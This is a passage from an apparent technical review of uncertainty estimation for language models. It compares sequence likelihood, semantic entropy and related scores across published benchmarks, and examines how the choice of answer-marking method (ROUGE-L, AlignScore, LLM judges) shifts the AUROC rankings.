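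Extra words may not be the only problem. If they were, MARS, which weights tokens by their contribution to the meaning, should recover some of the loss, but it reached only 0.58 on Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama models' token probabilities may also carry less information about correctness, and any instruction tuning could contribute, since LM-Polygraph used base models for its white-box tests. The best available explanation is a combination of differences in model and in output form. Separating the two would require running the Llama models with LM-Polygraph's prompts and length limit.

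### Arithmetic and code

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B got only about 2% of the GSM8K problems right. Nearly all the methods had an AUROC close to or below 0.5, but these values are unstable because so few answers were right. With reasoning, accuracy rose to about 70%. AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for sequence likelihood and from 0.46 to 0.88 for DegMat. BSDetector, which combines the agreement between samples with the model's judgement of its own answer, reached 0.93.

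DegMat's lead on GSM8K is the opposite of LM-Polygraph's result on the same dataset. The difference may come from which text the NLI model compares. Two correct solutions can look quite different and still end in the same number, so comparing only the final answers would help DegMat a great deal.

Ou and colleagues report that written reasoning improved the ranking measures by 16% on average for methods that compare several samples, and by 10% for methods that need one answer. Some of these measures rise with accuracy, so the averages partly reflect the models solving more problems. Methods designed for written reasoning did poorly. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, four versions of CoT-UQ, which draws on the steps of the reasoning, had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56. Topo-UQ, which compares several chains of reasoning as graphs, scored 0.45.

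On HumanEval, agreement between samples helped little. For Qwen3-4B with answers only, DegMat and sequence likelihood both had an AUROC of 0.48, while BSDetector had 0.76 and P(True) 0.64. It isn't obvious how an NLI model trained on ordinary sentences could judge whether two programs do the same thing. The order changed again on Llama-3.2-3B, where DegMat reached 0.61 and BSDetector 0.47. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the reported margins are about ±0.05, and many of the differences between methods are smaller than that.

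DegMat's advantage also shrinks on the one large model, DeepSeek-V3. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.57 with that model, compared with 0.84 on Llama-3.2-3B. Ou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods performed better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for this dataset. That is true of the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which for DegMat was 79.0 on DeepSeek-V3 and 75.3 on Llama-3.2-3B. But DeepSeek-V3 also answers more questions correctly, which raises this area even if the uncertainty estimates are no better.

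### Few models, and small ones

The white-box models in both studies have at most 13 billion parameters. The two larger or closed models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, appear only in tests that use their output text, so neither study measures how well sequence likelihood works on a large model.

The margins of error in LM-Polygraph's tables are mostly small, around 0.01, but they do not cover variation between models. On MMLU, mean token entropy has a PRR of 0.08 on Stable LM but 0.45 on Mistral, where it is nearly as good as sequence likelihood. The two models differ in size, developer and training data, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of these made the difference. Ou and colleagues include two sizes from each of two families, but with so few families, a pattern such as the weakness of sequence likelihood on Llama could be peculiar to that family.

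## Why the likelihood of one answer is hard to beat

In LM-Polygraph's question-answering tests, sequence likelihood had the best or joint best average on both models, although it uses one answer and many of its competitors use several. This seems odd because several answers contain more information than one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation. It derives both entropy and sequence likelihood from one definition of uncertainty by changing only the rule that scores a prediction.

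### Two scores from one definition

A *scoring rule* S(P, y) is a penalty for predicting the distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. The rule is *proper* if nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting a distribution other than the one the outcomes really come from. To get an uncertainty score, Aichberger and colleagues draw the outcomes from the language model's own distribution over answers and take the expected penalty:

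uncertainty = Σ P(y) × S(P, y)

The sum runs over every possible answer y. Under the *logarithmic score*, the penalty is −ln P(y), so the sum becomes −Σ P(y) ln P(y), which is the entropy of the distribution. Semantic entropy is the same sum taken over groups of answers instead of single answers.

Under the *zero-one score*, the penalty is 0 if y is the model's most probable answer, ŷ, and 1 if it is any other answer. Only the other answers add to the sum, and each adds its own probability, so

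uncertainty = 1 − P(ŷ)

The quantity 1 − P(ŷ) is the uncertainty score based on sequence likelihood, applied to the model's most probable answer, ŷ. If the model's probabilities were accurate, it would be the chance that ŷ is wrong.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to its three possible answers to a question. For another question, it assigns 0.6 to one answer and 0.01 to each of forty others. The entropy is 0.90 for the first question and 2.15 for the second, but the top answer has the same 0.4 chance of being wrong in both. Most comparisons mark only one answer per question, usually the top one or something close to it. How the remaining 0.4 is divided doesn't matter for that purpose, but it still changes the entropy.

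The full definition has a second part, which Aichberger and colleagues leave out. It accounts for other models that fit the same training data but might have a different top answer. Under the zero-one score, this part is P(ŷ) minus the average of P(ỹ), where ỹ is each alternative model's top answer and P is still the original model's probability. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.05, and the top answer is "Lyon" for half of the alternative models and "Paris" for the rest. The average is then 0.475, so the second part is 0.425, much more than the 0.10 from the likelihood alone. No one can run every alternative model, so work on entropy usually omits its version of this term too. As a result, neither score can detect when a model is confident only because of gaps in its training data.

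Researchers call the first part *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic*. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) doubt that current methods separate the two cleanly, because vague prompts, random sampling and ambiguous meanings affect both.

### What greedy decoding can miss

An exact search for the most probable answer is impractical, so Aichberger and colleagues use *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. They call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

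G-NLL = −(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln mₙ)

Here mᵢ is the highest token probability at step i.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because of the first token it chooses. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, with probability 0.55, or token B, with probability 0.45. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a likelihood of 0.275, while the answer that begins with B has a likelihood of 0.405. This error always makes the uncertainty too high, because the greedy answer can't be more likely than the most probable one. It may matter little in practice, since 0.275 is still the likelihood of the answer the user sees.

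Aichberger and colleagues tested how often greedy decoding misses the most likely sequence. They generated artificial distributions small enough to search completely, with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and sequences of two to four tokens. The probability of the greedy sequence was usually close to the true maximum. However, the task was fairly easy because the sequences were short and, with the 20-token vocabulary, two tokens shared about 85% of the probability at each step on average. Real answers are often much longer than four tokens.

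*Beam search* is more thorough than greedy decoding because it keeps several partial answers at once. On TriviaQA, it gave a slightly better AUROC than greedy decoding, and a randomly sampled answer gave a clearly worse one. Aichberger and colleagues take this as support for the theory, since a closer approximation to the most likely answer gave a better AUROC.

Their results for all three datasets are less clear-cut. Beam search with five beams changed AUROC by at most about 0.01 for short answers, but lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06 on every model for full-sentence answers. Beam search also changes the answers being graded, so the drop may not come from the score alone. Still, finding more probable sentences did not help identify wrong ones.

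### When one meaning has several wordings

The derivation treats every wording as a separate answer. The table shows what can go wrong when a model splits its probability between wordings of the same answer. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Possible answers | Top likelihood | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings | Probability of the top meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
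| "Paris" 0.45, "It is Paris" 0.45, "Lyon" 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| "Paris" 0.45, "Lyon" 0.45, "Nice" 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the model puts most of its probability on Paris, and in the second it splits most of it between two cities. In both rows, two answers tie for the top likelihood at 0.45. Ordinary entropy is also the same for both rows. Semantic entropy differs because it adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers together before measuring the spread.

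The last column applies the zero-one score to meanings instead of wordings. It separates the rows just as well, with an uncertainty of 0.10 for the first and 0.55 for the second. So the problem comes from treating wordings as answers, not from the zero-one rule. Aichberger and colleagues also derive this version, which they call *maximum cluster probability*, but leave testing it to later work. Estimating it would take several samples, so it would lose the greedy score's main practical advantage.

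Splitting also affects the ranking only if it is uneven across questions. If every answer had two equally likely wordings, all the likelihoods would be half as large and their order would stay the same. Uneven splitting is less likely when a prompt asks for a name or a number than when it asks for a sentence.

### Tests against semantic entropy

Aichberger and colleagues tested the greedy score on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary maths problems) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google Search). Each model answered once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The sampling-based scores used ten samples per question, at whichever of three temperatures worked best on held-out questions.

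The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models and three datasets. Under word overlap, an answer counted as right if it shared enough words with the reference. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B.

| Answers and marking | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy from counts | Greedy likelihood | Greedy likelihood, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
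| Short phrases, judge | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, judge | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The greedy score has the highest average in each row, but its lead is small, and for full sentences no score is much better than guessing. If we keep the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy is 72.9% with the greedy score and 72.0% with the best sampling-based score.

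The greedy score beat all five sampling-based scores in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer type and marking rule, and the difference was statistically significant in five. It lost all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama and the full-sentence comparisons on both versions of Falcon Mamba.

The results also depend on the dataset. On NQ-Open alone, at least one sampling-based score was ahead in 11 of the 18 combinations, though never by as much as 0.03. The best of five scores is more likely to win than any particular one, so this isn't evidence that a user should switch. Abbasli and colleagues found worse calibration on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and suggested that difficult or ambiguous questions might be responsible. Ambiguity could also make comparing meanings more useful, but the AUROC results can't confirm that.

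The conclusion is also limited because all five sampling-based scores are versions of entropy. Aichberger and colleagues did not include DegMat or SAR, which did better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA in LM-Polygraph. Their results support the greedy score over entropy, but don't establish that it beats every method that compares samples.

### Averaging per token

The last column of the table shows that averaging the greedy score per token lowered AUROC for all six models under all three conditions. The loss was at most 0.02 for short phrases. For full sentences it was 0.07 on average and about 0.12 for the two base Llama models, whose AUROC fell to 0.53.

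Aichberger and colleagues attribute the loss to averaging, which dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens. Suppose a wrong 15-token sentence contains a name with probability 0.2, a right four-token answer contains a name with probability 0.6, and every other token has probability 0.95. The negative log-likelihood is 2.33 for the wrong answer and 0.66 for the right one, so the wrong answer correctly appears more uncertain. After averaging over tokens, the values are 0.155 and 0.166, and the right answer appears slightly more uncertain.

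Averaging can change the order only when answers differ in length. Part of the loss might therefore also come from how answers were marked, because a score that penalises length would benefit if longer answers were marked wrong more often.

Averaging helped the entropy scores, raising mean AUROC from 0.68 to 0.69 for ordinary entropy and from 0.69 to 0.70 for semantic entropy. One possible reason is that a few long samples with very low likelihoods can dominate an entropy estimate, and averaging reduces their influence.

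Results on other tasks are mixed. In LM-Polygraph, averaging helped Stable LM but hurt Mistral on GSM8K, and it did not help with longer outputs. Averaging looks like a poor default for question answering, especially when answers are sentences, and it brings no consistent gain on other tasks.

### Too few samples make entropy too low

Semantic entropy did worse than the greedy likelihood even on full sentences, where varied wording should give it an advantage. The number of samples may be part of the reason. In the first Paris example, Paris has 90% of the probability and Lyon has 10%. The chance that all ten samples are Paris is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The estimated entropy is then zero, as it would be if Paris had all the probability, although the true value is 0.33. The chance of this is 73% with three samples and still 12% with twenty.

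The errors don't cancel out over many questions. Entropy computed from sample frequencies is too low on average whenever there is more than one possible meaning, because rare meanings tend to be missing from the sample. Ten samples also can't give an entropy above ln 10, or about 2.30, however many meanings the model could produce.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the problem on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Because the true entropy is unknown, they compared the count-based estimate from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100 samples. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 for Gemma 3 to 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset in which a question may have many correct answers, it reached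 2.04 for Mistral 7B, which is a typical error of about 1.4 nats.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a habitat from a small catch, and McCabe and colleagues adapt one of their solutions. It uses the number of meanings that appear exactly once, since many such meanings suggest that others are still unseen. The estimated *coverage* of the sample is

C = 1 − (meanings seen once) ÷ (number of samples)

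The correction multiplies each observed frequency p by C, to leave room for unseen meanings. It then gives extra weight to rare meanings, because they had a lower chance of appearing:

corrected entropy = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) ÷ (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

Suppose ten samples contain four meanings, with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two meanings appear once, so the coverage, C, is 0.8. The correction raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45. McCabe and colleagues' own version also uses EigV, the continuous estimate of the number of meanings, to set the coverage. This version had the lowest error for every model and dataset they tried, and on BioASQ it reduced Mistral's error from 2.04 to 0.73.

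A score can be too low everywhere and still rank answers well, so McCabe and colleagues also tested error detection. They compared the AUROC of eleven methods in pairs on all 20 combinations of model and dataset, then estimated a range of plausible ranks for each method. Their corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while both ordinary versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. The bias therefore seems to make semantic entropy somewhat worse at ranking answers. But EigV, which estimates only how many meanings there are, was among the top three.

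Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, came third or fourth. Aichberger and colleagues found the reverse, with semantic entropy having the higher average, so the benefit of grouping by meaning appears to depend on the models and questions. Grouping also introduces its own errors. If the NLI model puts two equivalent answers in separate groups, entropy becomes too high.

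Using the model's token probabilities doesn't remove the bias. In semantic entropy's white-box version, those probabilities determine the weight of each group in the sample, but a group missing from the sample still gets none. McCabe and colleagues found that the weights were nearly identical to simple frequencies in most cases.

Aichberger and colleagues also compare how many samples would be enough to estimate each quantity within an error ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. If the samples come directly from the model's distribution, the two bounds are

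top likelihood: N ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (total probability of answers within ε of the top)

entropy: N ≥ R² ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

"Within ε" refers to log-likelihood, and R is the range of log-likelihoods over all answers. Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is 0.05, R is 10, and the answers within ε of the most likely one have a total probability of 0.3. Ten samples are enough for the top likelihood, while the bound for entropy is 738 samples. The entropy bound covers the worst case, so far fewer may be enough in practice. Neither bound measures how well the score ranks answers, but together they show why a rare answer is a problem for entropy and mostly irrelevant to the top likelihood.

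### Quality per generated token

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports both the performance of each method and the number of tokens it used. With Qwen3.5-4B on CoQA, semantic entropy used an average of 195.9 tokens per question, compared with 19.4 for methods that need only one answer. This count excludes the NLI model, which can make up to 90 comparisons for ten answers if it checks every pair in both directions. Running the samples in parallel can keep the waiting time from growing tenfold, but the amount of computation still grows that much.

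Zhu and colleagues did not test plain sequence likelihood. Their single-answer score, *Logit Magnitude*, uses logits, the raw numbers the network produces before the software converts them to probabilities. It scores each token by the size of its largest positive logits, then averages the highest token scores in the answer so that many ordinary tokens don't obscure a few suspicious ones.

With Qwen3.5-4B, Logit Magnitude needed only one answer and about a tenth of the tokens that semantic entropy used. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, Logit Magnitude had an AUROC of 0.75 and semantic entropy had 0.76. On emrQA, which asks about patient records, Logit Magnitude had 0.77 and semantic entropy had 0.67.

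Some scores that use only one answer perform poorly, however. With Gemma 4 on NewsQA, a score based on the entropy of the token distributions had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.61, and LogTokU, another score based on logits, had 0.71. Logit Magnitude failed with Llama 3 on emrQA, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits.

They also tried stopping generation before the answer was complete. The software tracks the highest-scoring tokens and stops when no new token has entered that set for a while. On CoQA, this reduced the average length from 19.4 to 16.3 tokens and barely changed AUROC (0.793 to 0.791). The saving is small because the answers are short, and it disappears if the user wants the full answer.

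A further method, *MetaUE*, generates no tokens. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the Logit Magnitude score from the question alone. With Qwen3.5-4B on NewsQA, MetaUE reached an AUROC of 0.72, 0.04 below semantic entropy. Much of what these scores measure on that dataset may therefore be the difficulty of the question, which can be estimated before the model answers.

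## Whether the rankings survive a different way of marking answers

An AUROC depends on the marks given to the answers as much as on the uncertainty scores. People can mark a few hundred answers by hand, but a comparison across several models and datasets produces many thousands. Researchers therefore use an automatic *marker*, which the literature calls a correctness function, to decide which answers are right. Markers make mistakes, and some of them change which uncertainty score ranks first.

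### Random mistakes and shared ones

Random mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose a share p of the answers that pass are really wrong, the same share of those that fail are really right, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

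If p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 is measured as 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

The order can change when the marker's mistakes depend on something that also affects the score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call this a mutual bias, and their main example is answer length. Many studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this series as a share of the answer, and recall is its length as a share of the reference. The usual version, F1, combines them:

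F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is the single word "Paris" and an n-word answer contains it, recall is 1, precision is 1/n, and F1 is 2/(n + 1). With a cut-off of 0.5, a correct answer passes only if it has three words or fewer. The limit rises to five words at a cut-off of 0.3 and nineteen at 0.1. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words, so it fails at 0.3.

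The eight answers in the next table are invented. Each has a one-word reference answer and counts as correct if its F1 is at least 0.3.

| Answer | Words | Really right? | F1 | Marker's decision | Uncertainty from a useful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 0.67 | Right | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.60 |
| C | 4 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | Yes | 0.33 | Right | 0.40 |
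| E | 7 | Yes | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.10 |
| F | 8 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.35 |
| G | 10 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.70 |
| H | 12 | Yes | 0.15 | Wrong | 0.20 |

An "uncertainty score" that only counts words can be tested on the same answers. Four answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer is longer in eight of them, so the true AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing. But the marker fails E and H for being long, which leaves two answers marked right, six marked wrong and 12 pairs. The answer marked wrong is longer in ten of these, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

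The same two marking mistakes lower the useful score's AUROC from its true value of 15/16, or 0.94, to a measured 7/12, or 0.58, because the score correctly gave E and H low uncertainty. As a result, it ranks below the word count.

Sequence likelihood depends on more than answer length, but it penalises long answers, so a marking method that also penalises them makes it look better at measuring uncertainty than it is.

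### Eleven settings of the marker

Santilli and colleagues measured this effect on real answers from four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) on four question-answering datasets. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence". They tested each of eight uncertainty scores with each of seven markers, some at several cut-offs, and added answer length as a baseline.

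Four people each marked the same 450 answers from Qwen2.5 to find out which automatic markers to trust. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare texts through embeddings. The judge is Qwen2.5 72B, which received the question, the reference and the answer.

| Marker | Cut-off | Kappa with each of the four people | Correlation of passing with length |
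|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47 to 0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| Judge | None | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

Human markers agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the judge were about as good as another human marker. ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5 was useless because it marked almost every full-sentence answer wrong.

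A better cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 is hard to choose in advance. On TriviaQA, agreement was 0.41 to 0.47 at a cut-off of 0.1 and under 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, agreement was instead higher at 0.3 (0.38 to 0.48) than at 0.1 (0.10 to 0.13). A low cut-off may mark wrong answers as correct if they share a word with the reference, such as a date with the right month but the wrong year.

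### How far the order moved

Santilli and colleagues also report the rank correlation between each score and each marker's decisions. A positive number in the table below means the score indicated more confidence in answers that passed. For a given marker and set of answers, a higher correlation generally means a higher AUROC. The trained estimators are logistic regressions on the model's hidden state.

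| Score, read as confidence | Length | ROUGE-L F1 at 0.3 | AlignScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of the answer | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sequence likelihood | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Trained estimator, fitted on ROUGE-L marks | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary entropy | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, averaged per token | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Semantic entropy, not averaged | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
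| Mean token entropy | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Trained estimator, fitted on the judge's marks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An answer's shortness is the best predictor of whether it is correct when answers are marked with ROUGE-L, and sequence likelihood is close behind. When the judge marks them instead, shortness has no predictive value and sequence likelihood drops to near the bottom. Perplexity rises from last place to the upper half, because it tends to be lower for longer sentences, which lowers its rank under ROUGE-L.

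The two trained estimators differ only in the marks used to train them. The one trained on ROUGE-L marks mostly learned to recognise short answers. The one trained on the judge's marks may have an unfair advantage when the same judge marks the test answers, but it also ranks first when AlignScore, which was not used to train it, marks them.

The smaller differences are less certain. The correlations are rounded to one decimal, and sequence likelihood ranks just above perplexity under AlignScore but just below it under the judge. These results show that sequence likelihood had no large lead on these answers, but they don't show that perplexity is the better score.

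In an earlier workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (2024), Santilli and colleagues traced conflicting conclusions in two previous studies to the same effect. One study had marked answers by word overlap, and the other had used a language model.

### Choosing the most favourable marker

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a method's rank by choosing the marker that suits it best. They ran 14 uncertainty scores on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about a passage) with models from the Llama 3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 families. As a reference, they averaged the results from several language-model judges. They then searched for the marker and settings that most improved each score's rank. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each score finished in the top three.

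| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable marker |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, averaged per token | 56% | 67% |
| SentenceSAR | 44% | 56% |
| Greedy likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy, not averaged | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| SAR | 13% | 19% |

SentenceSAR is the part of SAR that compares samples, without the token weighting. Greedy likelihood ranks third when the judges are averaged but first when each score gets its most favourable marker. Choosing the best of many markers inevitably produces some increase, but the size varies between scores. Greedy likelihood, perplexity and the lowest token probability, which all need only one answer, gain 31 to 38 percentage points, while SAR gains 6.

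Some of the disagreement between marking methods comes from their software. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching runs of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations return zero if the answer or the reference is shorter than the runs being counted. A one-word answer that matches its reference exactly therefore gets zero, and most references in these datasets have only one or two words.

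### Several judges instead of one

A language-model judge can also mark the same answer correct once and incorrect the next time, because it samples its reply. Changing the prompt or the model may change the mark too. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04. That is larger than many of the gaps between methods, although methods evaluated with the same judge share some of this variation.

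Their remedy is to use several judges with different models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and going beyond about ten added little. Marking their whole set of experiments cost around $40. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

The other remedy is to choose tasks that need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used COLLIE, where a model must write text that meets stated constraints, and programming problems with automatic tests. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) takes the same approach with long answers that a program can check exactly.

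On COLLIE, most judges ranked the uncertainty scores quite differently from the exact check. Comparing an answer with a reference doesn't work well there, because two texts can satisfy the same constraints without resembling each other. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close to the exact ranking. Good agreement with people on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on another task.

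Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to combine their results. Each comparison of two uncertainty scores on one model and dataset counted as a game. No score was best on every kind of task. Elo ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

### Later checks

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared automatic judges with human marks for seven uncertainty scores. It sorted the judges by F1, which here measures how well their decisions match the human ones. With judges whose F1 was below 0.3, the AUROC of the worst scores hardly changed or even rose, and scores that should have ranked seventh ranked between second and fourth. Random mistakes would pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but preserve the expected order, so either the mistakes were related to the scores or the remaining gaps between AUROCs were too small to measure reliably.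 *Position* (2026) also found that changing the marker's cut-off made the rankings unstable.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that all methods performed much worse when a judge, rather than ROUGE, marked the answers. It also found that answer length could perform as well as much more complex methods, whereas length was useless under Santilli and colleagues' judge. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, length ranked in the top three more often than perplexity, even when results were averaged across judges.

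The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which limits how much longer a model's wrong answers can be than its correct ones. With a looser prompt, length may help predict errors. If so, removing the effect of length from every score would discard useful information, and a marking method that length doesn't affect would be better.

### Which earlier results hold up

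Sequence likelihood mostly still does well on short answers when the marking method changes. LM-Polygraph marked its question-answering tasks by direct checks or with AlignScore, which Santilli and colleagues found agreed well with people. Aichberger and colleagues' greedy score also still beat semantic entropy on short phrases when a judge replaced word overlap, though by a smaller margin.

The claim that sequence likelihood is better than sampling-based scores is less secure. Ielanskyi and colleagues, three of whom helped propose the greedy score, nevertheless found that two sampling-based scores reached the top three more often. Sequence likelihood remains competitive on short answers but doesn't consistently win.

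For full sentences, the results conflict even among studies that used judges. Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy likelihood did slightly better than semantic entropy, while Santilli and colleagues found that it did worse than the version of semantic entropy averaged per token. The studies also differ in their models and in the details of their entropy scores, so the way answers were marked can't be the only cause.

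The finding that sequence likelihood performs poorly on long outputs is easier to trust. A marking method that tends to mark long answers wrong would have made sequence likelihood look better, but LM-Polygraph still found that it performed poorly among answers of similar length.

Averaging per token seems to help semantic entropy, which did better with it in both re-analyses. For the likelihood of a single answer, the evidence is mixed. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that averaging hurt, while perplexity, which averages per token, did slightly better under Santilli and colleagues' judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues write that averaging is harmful in nearly all settings, but that claim doesn't fit their own question-answering results for semantic entropy.

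SAR performed consistently well in LM-Polygraph, but it reached the top three in only 13% of comparisons in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests. They conclude that weighting tokens by their importance usually does more harm than good. The two studies also used different models, so the change in how answers were marked may not explain the different results.

Neither re-analysis included DegMat or EigV, which did well in LM-Polygraph when AlignScore marked the answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AlignScore ranked methods differently from every other marker they tried, though they used its smaller model with default settings. Santilli and colleagues' human marks are a good reason to trust AlignScore on factual questions, but it could still share errors with DegMat's NLI model. Marking the same answers with several judges would show how much of DegMat's lead comes from shared errors.

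## Long answers and multi-step reasoning

Most answers in the comparisons so far are names, numbers or single sentences. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can run to thousands of tokens on a hard science question. Token probabilities and agreement between samples become harder to use at that length.

### Three probabilities in one solution

Suppose a model writes a chain of reasoning r and ends with a final answer a. The sequence likelihood of the whole text is

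P(r, a) = P(r) × P(a | r)

P(r) is the probability of the reasoning, and P(a | r) is the probability of the final answer once the model has written that reasoning. A third quantity is the probability of reaching a by any route, which adds up every possible chain of reasoning:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

Suppose six of ten sampled solutions to a problem end in 42 and four end in 36. The probability of the answer given the reasoning, P(a | r), might be 0.99 in all ten, because each solution leads directly to its own number. The joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, P(r, a), is tiny in all ten, because the model could have worded each solution in many other ways. Only the overall probability of the answer, P(a), estimated from the samples at about 0.6 for 42, reflects the model's uncertainty between the two answers.

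P(a | r) can also stay high after a mistake. If a solution contains "12 × 7 = 74" and continues with "74 + 6 = 80", the addition is correct and its tokens can have high probabilities, although the result should be 90.

Counting final answers gives an estimate of P(a). For the most common answer, this is Aichberger and colleagues' maximum cluster probability.

### Why length weakens sequence likelihood

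The negative log-likelihood of a text is a sum with one term per token. Suppose that choices of wording make each term vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a wrong answer contains one doubtful token that adds 1.5 to the sum. In a text of n tokens, the wording noise has a standard deviation of 0.3√n, but the gap between right and wrong answers is still 1.5. If the sums roughly follow a normal distribution, then

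AUROC = Φ( 1.5 ÷ (0.3 × √(2n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.96 for 4 tokens, 0.64 for 100 and 0.54 for 1,000. A real solution may contain several doubtful tokens, which would slow the decline.

Dividing by length doesn't help when texts are equally long, because it shrinks the gap and the noise by the same factor. This fits LM-Polygraph's length table, where the performance of perplexity fell as much as that of sequence likelihood.

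### Why long samples rarely match

Semantic entropy groups two answers together only if each entails the other, which is rare for long texts. Suppose a model can draw on 20 facts about a person, and each biography it writes mentions ten of them at random. The chance that two biographies mention the same ten facts is 1 in 184,756, so ten samples will almost always form ten groups. The entropy computed from the group counts is then at its maximum, whether the facts are true or invented.

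DegMat avoids this all-or-nothing grouping. But two of these biographies share only five facts on average, so its score would depend heavily on how many facts the model could choose from.

When a task has a short final answer, software can extract the answer from each sample and compare only those answers, so the wording and the choice of steps don't affect the score.

### Four methods on the same solutions

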